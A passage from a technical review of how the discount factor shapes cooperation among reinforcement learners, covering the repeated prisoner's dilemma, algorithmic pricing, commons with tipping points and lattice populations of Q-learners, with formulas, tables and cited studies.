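Next they reintroduced randomness by having the agents learn from batches of a few thousand rounds. The share that reached win-stay, lose-shift rose to more than 80 per cent, and came close to 100 for many settings. The researchers hypothesize that random fluctuations dislodge agents from always defecting and from grim trigger more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. Agents that updated after every round also came to cooperate almost all the time, but they needed about a million rounds, ten times as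 many as agents that learned in batches.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, turned this hypothesis into a formula and tested it at several values of γ. An agent abandons a strategy when noise reverses the order of two estimates, which is most likely where the estimates are close together. Leaving exploration aside, the narrowest gap under win-stay, lose-shift is γ(*R*−*P*) − (*T*−*R*), the net advantage of continuing to cooperate. Under mutual defection the gap is *P*−*S*, the amount a player loses by cooperating alone. Win-stay, lose-shift is harder to dislodge when its gap is the larger one, which requires

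$$\gamma > \frac{(T-R)+(P-S)}{R-P}.$$

This threshold is higher than the one for stability because it also depends on how low the reward is for cooperating alone. The table compares the two thresholds for the games in this section, without exploration.

| Payoffs (*T*, *R*, *P*, *S*) | Win-stay, lose-shift is stable above | It is harder to dislodge than mutual defection above |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | No γ below 1 | No γ below 1 |
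| 6, 4, 1, 0 | 0.67 | No γ below 1 |
| 1.5, 1, 0, −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1.25, 1, 0, −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

So in the second game, two patient learners could sustain cooperation but would probably spend more of their time defecting. Garrido-Merchán lists this as a general failing of noisy independent learners, which tend to reach the equilibrium that is safer if the partner does something unexpected, even if another equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff.

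Meylahn and Schäfer tested discount factors (γ) of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 with 380 sets of payoffs and nine pairs of learning and exploration rates. They ran each combination from ten starting points for 200 million rounds and measured how the agents divided their time between strategies, which they kept switching because they never stopped exploring. In these games, *T* was 1 and *S* was 0. When *P* is 0.1 and a tenth of moves are random, the full formula requires a γ of 0.54 if the reward for mutual cooperation is 0.8, and 0.85 if the reward is 0.7.

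The formula predicted very well whether the agents would both defect most of the time, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and a rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether they would both cooperate most of the time. When γ was above the threshold, mutual defection no longer dominated, but the agents did not always cooperate steadily. They often spent a good part of the game with one cooperating and the other defecting, and each took both roles about equally.

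Meylahn and Schäfer kept γ at or below 0.85 because the learners often failed to settle within 200 million rounds at higher values. Random variation in the value estimates grows as γ approaches 1. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2022) tested values of γ from 0.525 to 0.975, running 100 games for each of 150,000 combinations of settings. Cooperation became common only well inside the region where grim trigger could support it. The boundary depended on both γ and the lone cooperator's payoff, and a higher γ allowed cooperation at a worse payoff.

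Schaefer counted a pair as cooperative only if its strategies restored cooperation after mutual defection and did not let one player keep exploiting the other. Most qualifying pairs played win-stay, lose-shift, unconditional cooperation, or the alternation that Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift. These games usually lasted a million rounds, and the learners started with optimistic estimates. Starting with pessimistic estimates led to less cooperation, so the measured rates partly reflect the initial estimates, although the position of the boundary was robust to them. Across 24 laboratory versions of the game, in which a continuation probability replaced γ, people's cooperation rates correlated at more than 0.8 with those of Q-learners under similar conditions.

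### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

Policy-gradient learners usually end up defecting in this game. A high γ does not prevent this, because giving more weight to future rewards favors cooperation only if the partner already reciprocates. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's payoff in the current round by between 1 and 2. If it raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by *d*, the player gains at most 4γ*d* in that round, since the partner's cooperation adds at most 4 to the player's payoff. Even at γ = 1, *d* must exceed 1/4 before the next round can make up for the loss. Untrained partners move more or less at random, so *d* is close to 0, and both players learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate.

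Some learners also take account of how their own behaviour will change what the partner learns. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) compares them with ordinary gradient learners in a version of the game where a player can simulate its partner before moving. The ordinary learners learned to defect. When they started close to a strategy of simulating the partner and copying its move, they cooperated at first. But the best reply to a partner that copies is to cooperate without simulating it, so learning weakened the copying that had made defection unprofitable. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness among Q-learners. In the paper, learners that anticipated each other's updates kept simulating and cooperating.

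In the ordinary repeated game, the result depends on which kinds of learner are playing. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that learning-aware agents first learned to extort ordinary learners, pushing them to cooperate more while taking the larger share. When two agents that had learned to extort played each other, they moved towards cooperation. Groups with both kinds of learner came to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection.

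Both comparisons are between learning rules, and neither varies γ. They suggest that the delay between giving up reward and benefiting from it can be longer than a game. An agent that shapes its partner's learning gives up reward now to be treated better after the partner's next update. An ordinary learner's γ places no weight on that later benefit.

### Algorithms that set prices

Companies that compete on price also face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each can win customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. Cooperation in this case is collusion, which raises prices for buyers. In an influential experiment published in 2020 by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms remembered the last round's prices and learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being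 told to collude.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) ran the same kind of algorithm at different values of γ and measured profits on an index where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a monopoly would earn. The average rose from 0.20 at a γ of 0.1, which the paper classes as competitive or nearly so, to 0.65 at 0.95, the usual setting in this research. The averages for successive values of γ were 0.20, 0.20, 0.23, 0.34, 0.57 and 0.65, so most of the increase came at the higher settings. This is the clearest evidence in any of these games that a higher γ helps independent learners cooperate.

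Punishment could explain the pattern. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), algorithms with a γ of 0.95 learn to follow a departure from the shared high price almost always with a price cut, and then both return to the high price. This behavior closely resembles win-stay, lose-shift. The prospect of a price cut would do little to deter short-sighted algorithms.

However, the punishment works less well than it appears to. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms with a γ of 0.95, then made one algorithm in each pair cut its price for a single period. The cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. On average it gained 0.035 at once and lost 0.208 afterwards. But the best possible reply to each algorithm's strategy, allowing for its reactions, would have raised discounted profit by an average of 17.5 per cent, and only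 124 of the 2,048 algorithms were already using it. The algorithms had never tried the deviations that would have been profitable. Their high prices rested partly on deterrence and partly on incomplete learning, much as Bertrand's identical players can cooperate without finding out what a lone defection earns.

High prices can result from incomplete learning, which does not require patience, so a low γ does not reliably prevent them. The direct evidence from very short-sighted algorithms is modest, since at a γ of 0.1 profits were only slightly above the competitive benchmark. Algorithms without memory are a stronger example, because they cannot punish price cuts at any γ, yet their prices took a long time to fall in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*.

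Some pricing algorithms are trained without a discount factor. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of early experiments, describes a deep Q-network that maximised average profit and learned to collude faster than ordinary Q-learning, though it earned less in the end. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) also trains on average profit and applies a discount factor only afterwards, to judge whether an algorithm would have gained by deviating. The choice of discount factor therefore doesn't change the prices buyers pay. But a lower value makes more deviations count as profitable, and at 0 all of them do, so no outcome counts as collusion.

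## A commons that can collapse

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting is unprofitable only if the partner responds to it. In a shared environment that can collapse, the loss can come from the environment instead, so players may have a reason to cooperate even if they keep no record of each other's moves. The usual model is a stochastic game, which has several states, each with its own payoffs. The players' moves affect which state comes next. The models below have only two states, one good and one degraded, so the environment changes all at once rather than running down gradually like the apples in Harvest.

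### Two players and a tipping point

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) presents such a model for problems like climate change, with players that represent cities or states. In the good state, each player can contribute an amount *c* to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor *r*, and all *N* players share it equally. With two players and *r* at 1.2, a contribution of 1 returns only 0.6 to the player who made it, although it returns 1.2 to the pair.

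Besides *c*, *r*, *N* and the discount factor (γ), the model has three parameters:

- The collapse leverage, *q*, is the chance per round that the environment collapses if everyone defects. The chance falls in proportion to the share of defectors, and is zero if nobody defects.
- The recovery probability, *p*, is the chance per round that a degraded environment recovers, whatever the players do.
- The severity, *L*, is what each player loses in the round of the collapse and in every degraded round after it.

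Barfuss (2024), in *Dynamic Interactions*, a set of lecture notes, solves the two-player version. The players see only the current state, so they cannot punish each other. If the partner always cooperates, a player who also cooperates earns *c*(*r*−1) in every round. A player who defects earns more while the good state lasts, but collapses the environment with probability *q*/2 per round. Writing *A* for 1−γ+γ*p*, cooperation gives the higher discounted return when

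$$L > \frac{c\left[(2-r)A - \gamma q(r-1) - \tfrac{1}{2}Aqr\right]}{q(1+\gamma p)}.$$

Above this loss, greed is no longer a reason to defect. If the partner always defects, the loss has to satisfy a different condition:

$$L > \frac{c\,(2-r)(2-q)(A+\gamma q)}{2q(1+\gamma p)}.$$

Above this threshold, fear is no longer a reason to defect either. The table gives both thresholds for an example with *c* = 1, *r* = 1.2, a 20 per cent chance of collapse when both defect, and a 1 per cent chance of recovery.

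| γ | Loss that removes greed | Loss that removes fear | Best choice if the loss is 1 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.40 | 3.60 | Defect |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 2.17 | Defect |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.03 | Do what the partner does |
| 0.99 | No loss needed | 0.78 | Cooperate |

With a loss of 1 and fixed costs, benefits and risks, the type of game depends on γ. Below 0.67, it is a tragedy of the commons, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Between 0.67 and 0.91, it is a coordination game, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Above 0.91, each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, which Barfuss and colleagues call a comedy of the commons.

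### When patience is not enough

Barfuss and colleagues found that patience has this effect when collapse is severe and distant in time. Agents don't need patience to cooperate if collapse is likely to come immediately. In the example, raising *q* from 0.2 to 1 makes cooperation the best choice even when γ is 0, because a defector may suffer the collapse in the same round.

They also found conditions under which the tragedy persists even when agents care strongly about the future. In the example, patience can fall short in two ways. If the loss is 0.5 instead of 1, fear remains at every γ, so patience can at most produce a coordination game. If the loss is 1 but the recovery probability exceeds 0.5, patience cannot even remove greed. A degraded state then lasts less than two rounds on average, and exploiting a cooperative partner is profitable at any γ.

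The Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of the work, *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), explains that a larger group needs a more severe threat. A single defector adds only *q*/*N* to the chance of collapse, while the amount it saves by not contributing hardly changes as the group grows. At a γ of 0.99 in the example, the loss needed to remove greed is 0.65 for ten players and 9.5 for a hundred, and the loss needed to remove fear is 7.8 for ten and 85 for a hundred.

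For a large group, the loss that removes greed is approximately

$$L \approx N\,\frac{c\,(1-\gamma+\gamma p)}{q(1+\gamma p)}.$$

The growth factor *r* does not appear in this expression. Barfuss and colleagues stress this because *r* is usually regarded as the source of the dilemma. In a large group, an individual gets back almost nothing from its own contribution, whatever the value of *r*. The required loss still depends heavily on patience, falling from 2.5 per group member at a γ of 0.5 to 0.1 at 0.99.

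The thresholds also matter when players disagree about the size of the threat. Suppose two players both have a γ of 0.95, but one expects a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0.5. The first should cooperate whatever the other does, while the second should cooperate only if the first is likely to. Barfuss and colleagues suggest that polarised beliefs about climate change can threaten global agreements in this way.

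### When patience creates the dilemma

In the 2020 model, players affect each other through both the common pool and the environment. *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements* (Barfuss, Donges and Bethge, 2024) removes the common pool. In the resulting model, as described in *Ex*, an exercise for Barfuss's course, each player either conserves or intensifies its use of the environment, and its immediate benefit does not depend on the other player's choice. Intensifying brings more now but can cause a collapse, after which both players can only wait for recovery.

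Let intensifying be worth 1, conserving 0.5 and a degraded round 0, with a recovery probability of 0.1. Solving the model for three levels of collapse risk gives these thresholds for γ:

| Chance of collapse per round if both intensify | Both are better off if both conserve | Conserving is best if the partner conserves | Conserving is best whatever the partner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Above 0.976 | Never | Never |
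| 20% | Above 0.81 | Above 0.976 | Never |
| 40% | Above 0.34 | Above 0.81 | Above 0.91 |

With a 20 per cent risk and γ = 0.7, both players prefer to intensify and accept the collapses. There is no social dilemma, because neither would gain from an agreement to conserve. A single manager choosing for the whole resource would also intensify. At γ = 0.9, the manager would conserve but two separate players would not, so the same environment becomes a dilemma. Two players can sustain conservation only if γ is above 0.976.

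If the discount factor were varied in this game, the players would intensify at both 0.7 and 0.9, but for different reasons. At 0.7, collapse is acceptable under their objective. At 0.9 it isn't, but they intensify anyway because each player gets the whole gain from doing so and bears only part of the damage. The frequency of collapse alone would not reveal this difference.

A risk that players cannot influence makes them more impatient, which can make conserving less attractive. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic analysis of concern for future generations, finds that extinction risk has this effect on societies and so weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it. In the two-player model, a 5 per cent chance per round that an outside disaster ends the game multiplies γ by 0.95, like a continuation probability. Two players with a γ of 0.95 then behave as if it were 0.90. At a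 collapse risk of 40 per cent, that is just too low for conserving to be best whatever the partner does. A higher risk from the players' own actions has the opposite effect and lowers every threshold in the table.

### Where learners start

The incentives alone don't determine what agents learn in the coordination range, so Barfuss and colleagues also modelled learning with an actor-critic method, the same general kind the Cleanup agents used. The Stockholm Resilience Centre compares the resulting dynamics to evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread.

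In the first example, with a loss of 1 per round, if the partner cooperates with a fixed probability, cooperating is the better choice when that probability exceeds 85 per cent at a γ of 0.7, 40 per cent at 0.8 and 4 per cent at 0.9. Two identical learners of this kind that start by choosing at random, and learn without noise, would therefore move towards defection at 0.7 and towards cooperation at 0.8, with the dividing line at about 0.78. So within the coordination range, a higher γ makes cooperation stable and also lets agents reach it from less cooperative starting points.

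### A test for stable policies

The calculations so far apply to particular games. The test for stability that Geng and colleagues applied to the repeated prisoner's dilemma works for any small game whose rules are known. Take a policy *g*, which prescribes one action *g*(*o*) for each situation *o* that an agent can observe. Assume that everyone follows it, and calculate the value of each possible action when the agent returns to the policy afterwards:

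$$Q_g(o,a) = R(o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o,a,o')\,Q_g\big(o',g(o')\big).$$

Here *R* is the average immediate reward and *T* is the probability that the agent observes *o′* next. The policy is stable if the prescribed action is strictly better than every other action in every situation:

$$Q_g\big(o,g(o)\big) > Q_g(o,a)\quad\text{for all } a \neq g(o).$$

If every prescribed action is better than the alternatives by some margin, small errors in the agents' estimates don't change their choices. Each agent then faces a stationary environment, so its errors shrink. If another action is strictly better in even one situation, the learners cannot settle on the policy. Geng and colleagues proved that the same margin condition ensures stability under actor-critic learning.

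Their two-state game is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by *b*_A in the good state or *b*_B in the degraded state. The next round is in the good state if both players cooperate and in the degraded state if either defects. Each player sees the current state but not what the partner did.

Suppose that both players cooperate in both states, with a cost of 1 and benefits of 3 and 1.5. A player who defects once saves 1 now. In the next round the partner still cooperates, but its cooperation is worth 1.5 instead of 3. After that the good state returns. At a γ of 0.5, steady cooperation is worth 4 and a single defection followed by cooperation is worth 4.25. At 0.8, the values are 10 and 9.8. In general, cooperation in both states is stable when

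$$\gamma(b_A-b_B) > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma > \frac{c}{b_A-b_B}.$$

In this example the threshold is 2/3. If the benefit in the degraded state is 2.2 instead of 1.5, defecting loses only 0.8 in the next round, less than the 1 it saves, so no γ below 1 is high enough.

| Benefits in the good and degraded states | Cooperating in both states is stable above | Cooperating only in the good state is stable above |
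|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 and 2.2 | No γ below 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Players who cooperate only in the good state need less patience, because defecting leads to a much larger loss. One defection degrades the environment, both players then defect, and the environment never recovers. The strategy works like grim trigger, except that players respond to the state of the environment instead of remembering their partner's defection. Defecting in both states is also stable at every γ if random moves are rare.

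Unconditional cooperation can be stable here, unlike in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a defector degrades the environment even if its partner never retaliates.

All this depends on the learner seeing the state. To a Q-learner that cannot tell the two states apart, defecting looks better by exactly *c* at any γ, as it does to the learners without memory in the repeated game. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* notes that earlier evolutionary models assumed players know the current state, and examines how this knowledge affects whether they learn to cooperate.

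### Larger groups

Geng and colleagues extended the game to groups of *k* players who contribute to a common pool. Contributions grow by a factor *r*_A in the good state and *r*_B in the degraded one. The chance of degradation equals the share of players who defect, and the environment recovers only if everyone cooperates. Cooperation in both states is stable when

$$k < r_A + \gamma(r_A - r_B),$$

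provided that γ(*r*_A−*r*_B) is at least 1. With *r*_A at 3.5 and *r*_B at 1.2, the limit is 4.65 at a γ of 0.5, so four members can sustain cooperation. At 0.99 it is 5.78, so five can. Six cannot at any γ.

The proviso ensures that players are willing to repair a degraded environment. Without it, the group size must also be below *r*_B/(1−γ(*r*_A−*r*_B)). At a γ of 0.25, for example, each of four players would help maintain the good state if the others did, but would not help restore it. They need a γ above 0.30 to do both.

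Patience seems to add little in these groups, since raising γ from 0.5 to 0.99 allows only one more member. The reason is that the environment recovers after a single round of full cooperation. Geng and colleagues also give a more general formula, in which full cooperation restores the good state only with probability *h* per round:

$$k < r_A + \frac{\gamma(r_A-r_B)}{1-\gamma+\gamma h}.$$

The willingness to repair again imposes a separate condition, which the table takes into account.

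| γ | Largest cooperative group if recovery is certain | Largest cooperative group if recovery has a 10% chance per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | None |
| 0.9 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 24 |

Slow recovery makes a defection far more harmful to patient players, because the damage lasts for many rounds. It also delays the benefits of repair, so players with a γ of 0.5 are unwilling to give up immediate reward for them. As in the model of Barfuss and colleagues, patience has the largest effect when recovery is slow.

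Groups can be larger still if their members cooperate only in the good state. When recovery is certain, this strategy is stable for up to five members at a γ of 0.5 and about 250 at 0.99, and the limit keeps rising as γ approaches 1. But a single random defection can start a collapse, and the environment then recovers only if every member happens to cooperate in the same round.

### Random moves can make patience harmful

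These thresholds assume that agents almost never make random moves. When exploration is more common, grim trigger has an upper limit on γ as well as a lower one. Suppose that cooperation costs 1 and is worth 5 to the partner, and that each player chooses at random in a fraction ε of rounds. The results of Geng and colleagues then give these ranges for the ordinary repeated game:

| ε | Grim trigger is stable for γ | Win-stay, lose-shift is stable for γ |
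|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Between 0.20 and 0.985 | Above 0.26 |
| 0.1 | Between 0.23 and 0.89 | Above 0.32 |

The upper limit arises because a partner that has stopped cooperating still occasionally cooperates by accident. If the player cooperates in the same round, mutual cooperation resumes. A very patient player values this enough to abandon grim trigger and keep cooperating while it waits for the accident. An impatient player doesn't think the wait is worthwhile.

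Cooperating only in the good state has the same weakness. With benefits of 3 and 1.5 and an ε of 0.1, it is stable only for γ between 0.38 and 0.96. Cooperating in both states is stable for any γ above a threshold, which exploration raises from 0.67 to 0.74. If agents choose at random in more than about 37 per cent of rounds, no γ is high enough to make cooperating in both states stable.

Exploration can also produce cooperation that does not depend on patience. Geng and colleagues found that in a prisoner's dilemma without memory or changing states, optimistic Q-learners can stay close to the point where both moves look equally good and cooperate most of the time. This happens when ε is below 1−√(*c*/*b*), a limit that does not contain γ. As with other learners without memory, cooperation lasts only because the agents estimate the value of defecting inaccurately.

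### Reputation

In a large population, players may never meet the same partner twice, so a defector has to expect worse treatment from strangers. Geng and colleagues modelled this with reputations. A player who cooperates gets a good reputation, and one who defects gets a bad one. Players following the discriminator strategy cooperate with partners of good reputation and defect against the rest. Each player sees its partner's reputation with probability *v*, and otherwise assumes that it is good. The strategy is stable against defection towards well-regarded partners when

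$$\gamma v > \frac{c}{b}.$$

The chance that a partner sees a player's reputation multiplies γ, much as a continuation probability does. If the benefit is three times the cost, the threshold for γ is 0.33 when partners always see reputations and 0.67 when they see them half the time. If partners see reputations less than a third of the time, no γ is high enough.

This simple rule also gives a bad reputation to players who defect only to punish. In the analysis, Geng and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring agents to defect against partners with bad reputations and letting them learn only how to treat other partners. They also tested eight more complex norms under which justified punishment does not harm a player's reputation. When reputations are always visible and random moves are rare, the cooperative strategies for all eight norms are stable if γ exceeds *c*/*b*.

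### What the simulations tested

Geng and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each mechanism, starting from agents that preferred to defect in every situation. In the two-state game, with benefits of 5 and 2, the agents consistently learned to cooperate in both states. With reputations, they moved from defection to the discriminator strategy. In the group game, with growth factors of 2.8 and 1.2, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew. Under the formula, the limit for these factors is four members.

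All these simulations used a γ of 0.999, far above the thresholds of 0.33 for the two-state game and 0.22 for reputation. They confirm that very patient agents can learn policies that are stable in theory. They don't test whether cooperation disappears at the predicted thresholds, which would require varying γ across each one. The high γ also affects which kind of cooperation the agents could learn. Exploration fell to 1 per cent by the end, and at that rate cooperating only in the good state is unstable above a γ of about 0.985, though agents with a γ of 0.9 could have settled on it.

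Mutual defection is also stable, so agents that start there need random variation to escape. Geng and colleagues had agents learn from batches of experience, which makes the variation between updates inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. In a Stag Hunt, agents moved from defection to cooperation sooner when batches were smaller. The formula for how often they switch covers only games without memory or changing states, and γ cancels out of it. For the two-state game, the theory gives the value of γ at which cooperation becomes stable, but not how long learners take to reach cooperation.

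In another simulation, agents chose between 100 complete strategies for the repeated game instead of single moves. They judged each strategy by its long-run average payoff, so they did not discount. The population first turned to defection, then to tit-for-tat, then to a more generous version that sometimes forgives a defection. It ended up cycling between generous, unconditional and contrary strategies, with cooperation staying close to 100 per cent. Cooperation persisted even though no single strategy was stable, and testing policies individually would not reveal this.

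The test is also hard to apply to larger games. When everyone follows the same policy, a game with two observable states and two moves has only four policies to check, but with 20 observable states it has more than a million. The researcher must also know how every combination of moves changes the environment. An agent in Harvest can see far more than 20 arrangements of apples and players, so nobody can find the game's threshold by listing policies.

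## Populations of Q-learners on networks

Researchers who study larger populations mostly rely on simulation. A common model places simple Q-learners on a square lattice, where each agent plays only its neighbours. These simulations take little enough compute to repeat at many settings, and several studies have varied the discount factor (γ). In most of them, cooperation rises with γ, but only if the learning rate is low. In a few cases it falls again at the highest values of γ.

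### Cooperation at 0.9 but not at 0.7

In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,500 agents playing a mild prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1.1 and a lone cooperator gets −0.1. In each round, an agent makes a single move against all its neighbours and receives the average payoff. Before moving, it observes only how many neighbours cooperated in the last round. The learning rate was 0.1, agents moved at random 1 per cent of the time, and each run lasted two million rounds.

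The researchers varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12. At a γ of 0.9, cooperation was highest with three neighbours. Agents with three neighbours cooperated for about 6 rounds at a time and then defected for about 15, which implies that they cooperated a little under 30 per cent of the time. Lowering γ reduced cooperation, and at 0.7 or below it was negligible regardless of the number of neighbours.

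This is much more patience than the theory of two-player games suggests. With these payoffs, if random moves are rare, grim trigger is stable when γ is above 0.09 and win-stay, lose-shift is stable when γ is above 0.10. But Ku and colleagues' agents could not play either strategy, because both depend on the player's own last move, which these agents did not observe.

*Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used the same payoffs, learning rate, exploration rate and γ of 0.9 on a lattice where each agent had four neighbours. Each agent included its own last move in its count of cooperators, and agents cooperated about 47 per cent of the time even without punishment. The extra information may explain the difference, but these runs also lasted at least five times as long.

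Ku and colleagues attribute the peak at three neighbours to a balance between having too little information and having too much to learn from. With only one neighbour, agents cooperated no more than if they had moved at random. This may also be because of how neighbours were assigned. Each agent seems to have chosen its neighbours independently from the four nearest, so with one neighbour each, an agent's choice had only a one in four chance of being mutual. Most agents would therefore have been playing someone who could not respond to them, which patience cannot help.

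### How a learner comes to keep its neighbours cooperating

In this game, defecting always brings exactly 0.1 more in the current round, however many neighbours cooperate. A Q-learner can still come to prefer cooperation, because it also values the next situation:

1. The starting estimates are random, so about half the agents cooperate at first. Defecting brings more at once, and cooperation declines.
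2. Many agents now have mostly defecting neighbours and earn little. Their value estimates for that situation fall, while those for situations with more cooperators stay higher.
3. Some neighbours happen to cooperate more when others do. Around them, cooperating tends to lead to a better situation than defecting does, and this raises the estimate for cooperating.
4. If γ times the difference in value between the two next situations is more than 0.1, the agent prefers to cooperate. Its neighbours then see one more cooperator, and those that have learned to reciprocate are more likely to cooperate too.

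A simple calculation shows how much influence an agent needs over its neighbours. Suppose that cooperating once raises the share of neighbours who cooperate in the next round by *d*. This raises the agent's payoff in that round by 1.1*d*. If the effect then shrinks to a fraction *m* of its size with each further round, cooperating is worthwhile when

$$\frac{1.1\,\gamma d}{1-\gamma m} > 0.1.$$

| γ | Rise needed if the effect lasts one round | Rise needed if 80% of the effect carries over each round |
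|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 percentage points | 10.9 percentage points |
| 0.7 | 13 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 1.9 |

A higher γ makes little difference if neighbours respond only once. But if one cooperative move starts a longer spell of cooperation, raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 halves the influence an agent needs. The calculation may also explain why agents in large neighbourhoods cooperate less. One agent's move is a quarter of what a neighbour observes if that neighbour has four neighbours, and a twelfth if it has twelve.

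The agents' learned values are consistent with this account. In Ku and colleagues' simulations, agents were more likely to prefer cooperation when a larger share of their neighbours cooperated. In Zhao and colleagues' version, where cooperators sometimes gave up some of their payoff to punish defectors, agents on average learned to cooperate if at least two of the five players in their neighbourhood, themselves included, had cooperated, and to defect otherwise.

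Agents in groups that share a common pool also prefer to avoid bad situations. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, placed 10,000 agents on a lattice, where each played in a group with its four neighbours. The game multiplied each contribution of 1 by a factor *r* and divided the result equally among the group. Agents observed only whether their neighbours included more cooperators than defectors, fewer, or an equal number.

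When *r* is 3.32, a contributor gets back 0.664 of its contribution and loses 0.336. An agent with one contributing neighbour earns 0.328 by contributing and 0.664 by defecting. But defecting makes that neighbour more likely to stop contributing, and an agent among four defectors can earn no more than 0. Contributing is worthwhile if it raises the value of the next situation by 0.37 when γ is 0.9, or by 0.67 when γ is 0.5. Among the values tested, cooperation emerged only when γ was high and the learning rate was low.

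Cooperators in this game remained scattered across the lattice. In older models, where agents copy successful neighbours, cooperators survive by forming clusters that limit their contact with defectors. The Q-learners did not need clusters. At a γ of 0.9, they began to cooperate at an *r* of about 3.29, compared with 4.59 for agents that copied neighbours.

In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), each agent belonged to five overlapping groups and could act differently in each. In each group, it observed its own last move and how many others had contributed. At a γ of 0.9, cooperation emerged at an *r* of about 2.67, where a contributor loses 0.466 in the current round. Agents reciprocated more readily when they were far-sighted and rarely explored.

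### Reputation and larger clusters

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, added reputation to a harsher prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting brings 0.42 more in the current round. Each agent has a reputation between 0 and 1, which rises by 0.2 when the agent cooperates and falls by 0.2 when it defects. The higher the average reputation of an agent's four neighbours, the more its reward depends on their payoffs instead of its own. Each agent observes the number of cooperators among itself and its neighbours, and the exploration rate is 1 per cent.

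With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, raising γ greatly increased cooperation. When γ and the learning rate were both varied between 0.02 and 0.98, cooperation appeared only where γ was high and the learning rate was low.

Reputation reduces the need for patience because it changes what agents are rewarded for. From the paper's formula, the immediate loss from cooperating is

$$0.42\,(1-\rho) - 0.355\,\rho,$$

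where *ρ* is the average reputation of the neighbours. The loss is 0.42 when they have no reputation and only 0.03 when their average reputation is 0.5, the average at the start. Above 0.54, cooperating pays at once, whatever the value of γ. Patience is therefore probably most important early on, when defection spreads and reputations fall. It helps some agents to keep cooperating until reputations recover.

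The starting conditions can also determine the outcome. With γ at 0.9, reputation steps of 0.5 and a temptation of 0.47, some runs ended with about 80 per cent cooperation and others with complete defection. Averaging such runs could give a moderate cooperation rate even though few populations were moderately cooperative.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect of γ in a 2023 lattice model by Wang, Yang, Liu and Chen, in which agents updated their strategies with a deep Q-network. Raising γ enlarged the clusters of cooperators until the whole population cooperated. The temptation to defect had little influence, which is surprising because cooperation should require a higher γ when the temptation is greater.

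The studies described so far in this section are not fully independent. Li Chen of Shaanxi Normal University is an author of all of them except the one by Wang, Yang, Liu and Chen, and most of them use the same default settings. Their agreement is good evidence about this family of models but weaker evidence about multi-agent learning in general.

### Why the learning rate matters

A higher learning rate, α, makes value estimates noisier. If the results of successive updates vary independently around a fixed average, the variance of the estimate is α/(2−α) times that of a single result. The estimate's typical error is therefore 23 per cent of a single result's when α is 0.1, and 82 per cent when α is 0.8.

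The immediate gain from defecting is the same in every round, so an agent can learn it even with noisy estimates. The later benefit of cooperating depends on several neighbours, who may be exploring or changing their strategies, and becomes clear only over many rounds. With a high learning rate, new rewards overwrite what the agent learned from earlier rounds too quickly for this benefit to show. Raising γ gives more weight to the later benefit, but also to random variation in the estimates of future rewards. This may be why the highest levels of cooperation require both a high γ and a low learning rate.

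In the reputation model with γ at 0.9, raising only the learning rate turned a highly cooperative population into one that always defected. A γ that supports cooperation at one learning rate may therefore not support it at another.

Ku and colleagues found that raising the learning rate reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods but increased it in large ones. An agent with 12 neighbours has to learn values for each possible number of cooperating neighbours, from 0 to 12. It rarely sees some of these cases, so it benefits from learning more from each experience.

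A low γ does not always eliminate cooperation either. The 2026 review describes two Q-learners whose temptation to defect was 0.2. They cooperated most when γ was high and the learning rate low, but they still maintained a moderate level of cooperation when both were low. The lattice results at a γ of 0.7 therefore do not establish a minimum γ for cooperation among Q-learners in general.

### When a higher discount factor reduces cooperation

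In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) found that cooperation peaked below the highest value of γ. Their agents also played a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, but each observed only its own last move. An agent's reward combined its payoff with its reputation, which rose by one point out of 100 when it cooperated and fell by one when it defected. The learning rate was 0.1 and the exploration rate was 1 per cent.

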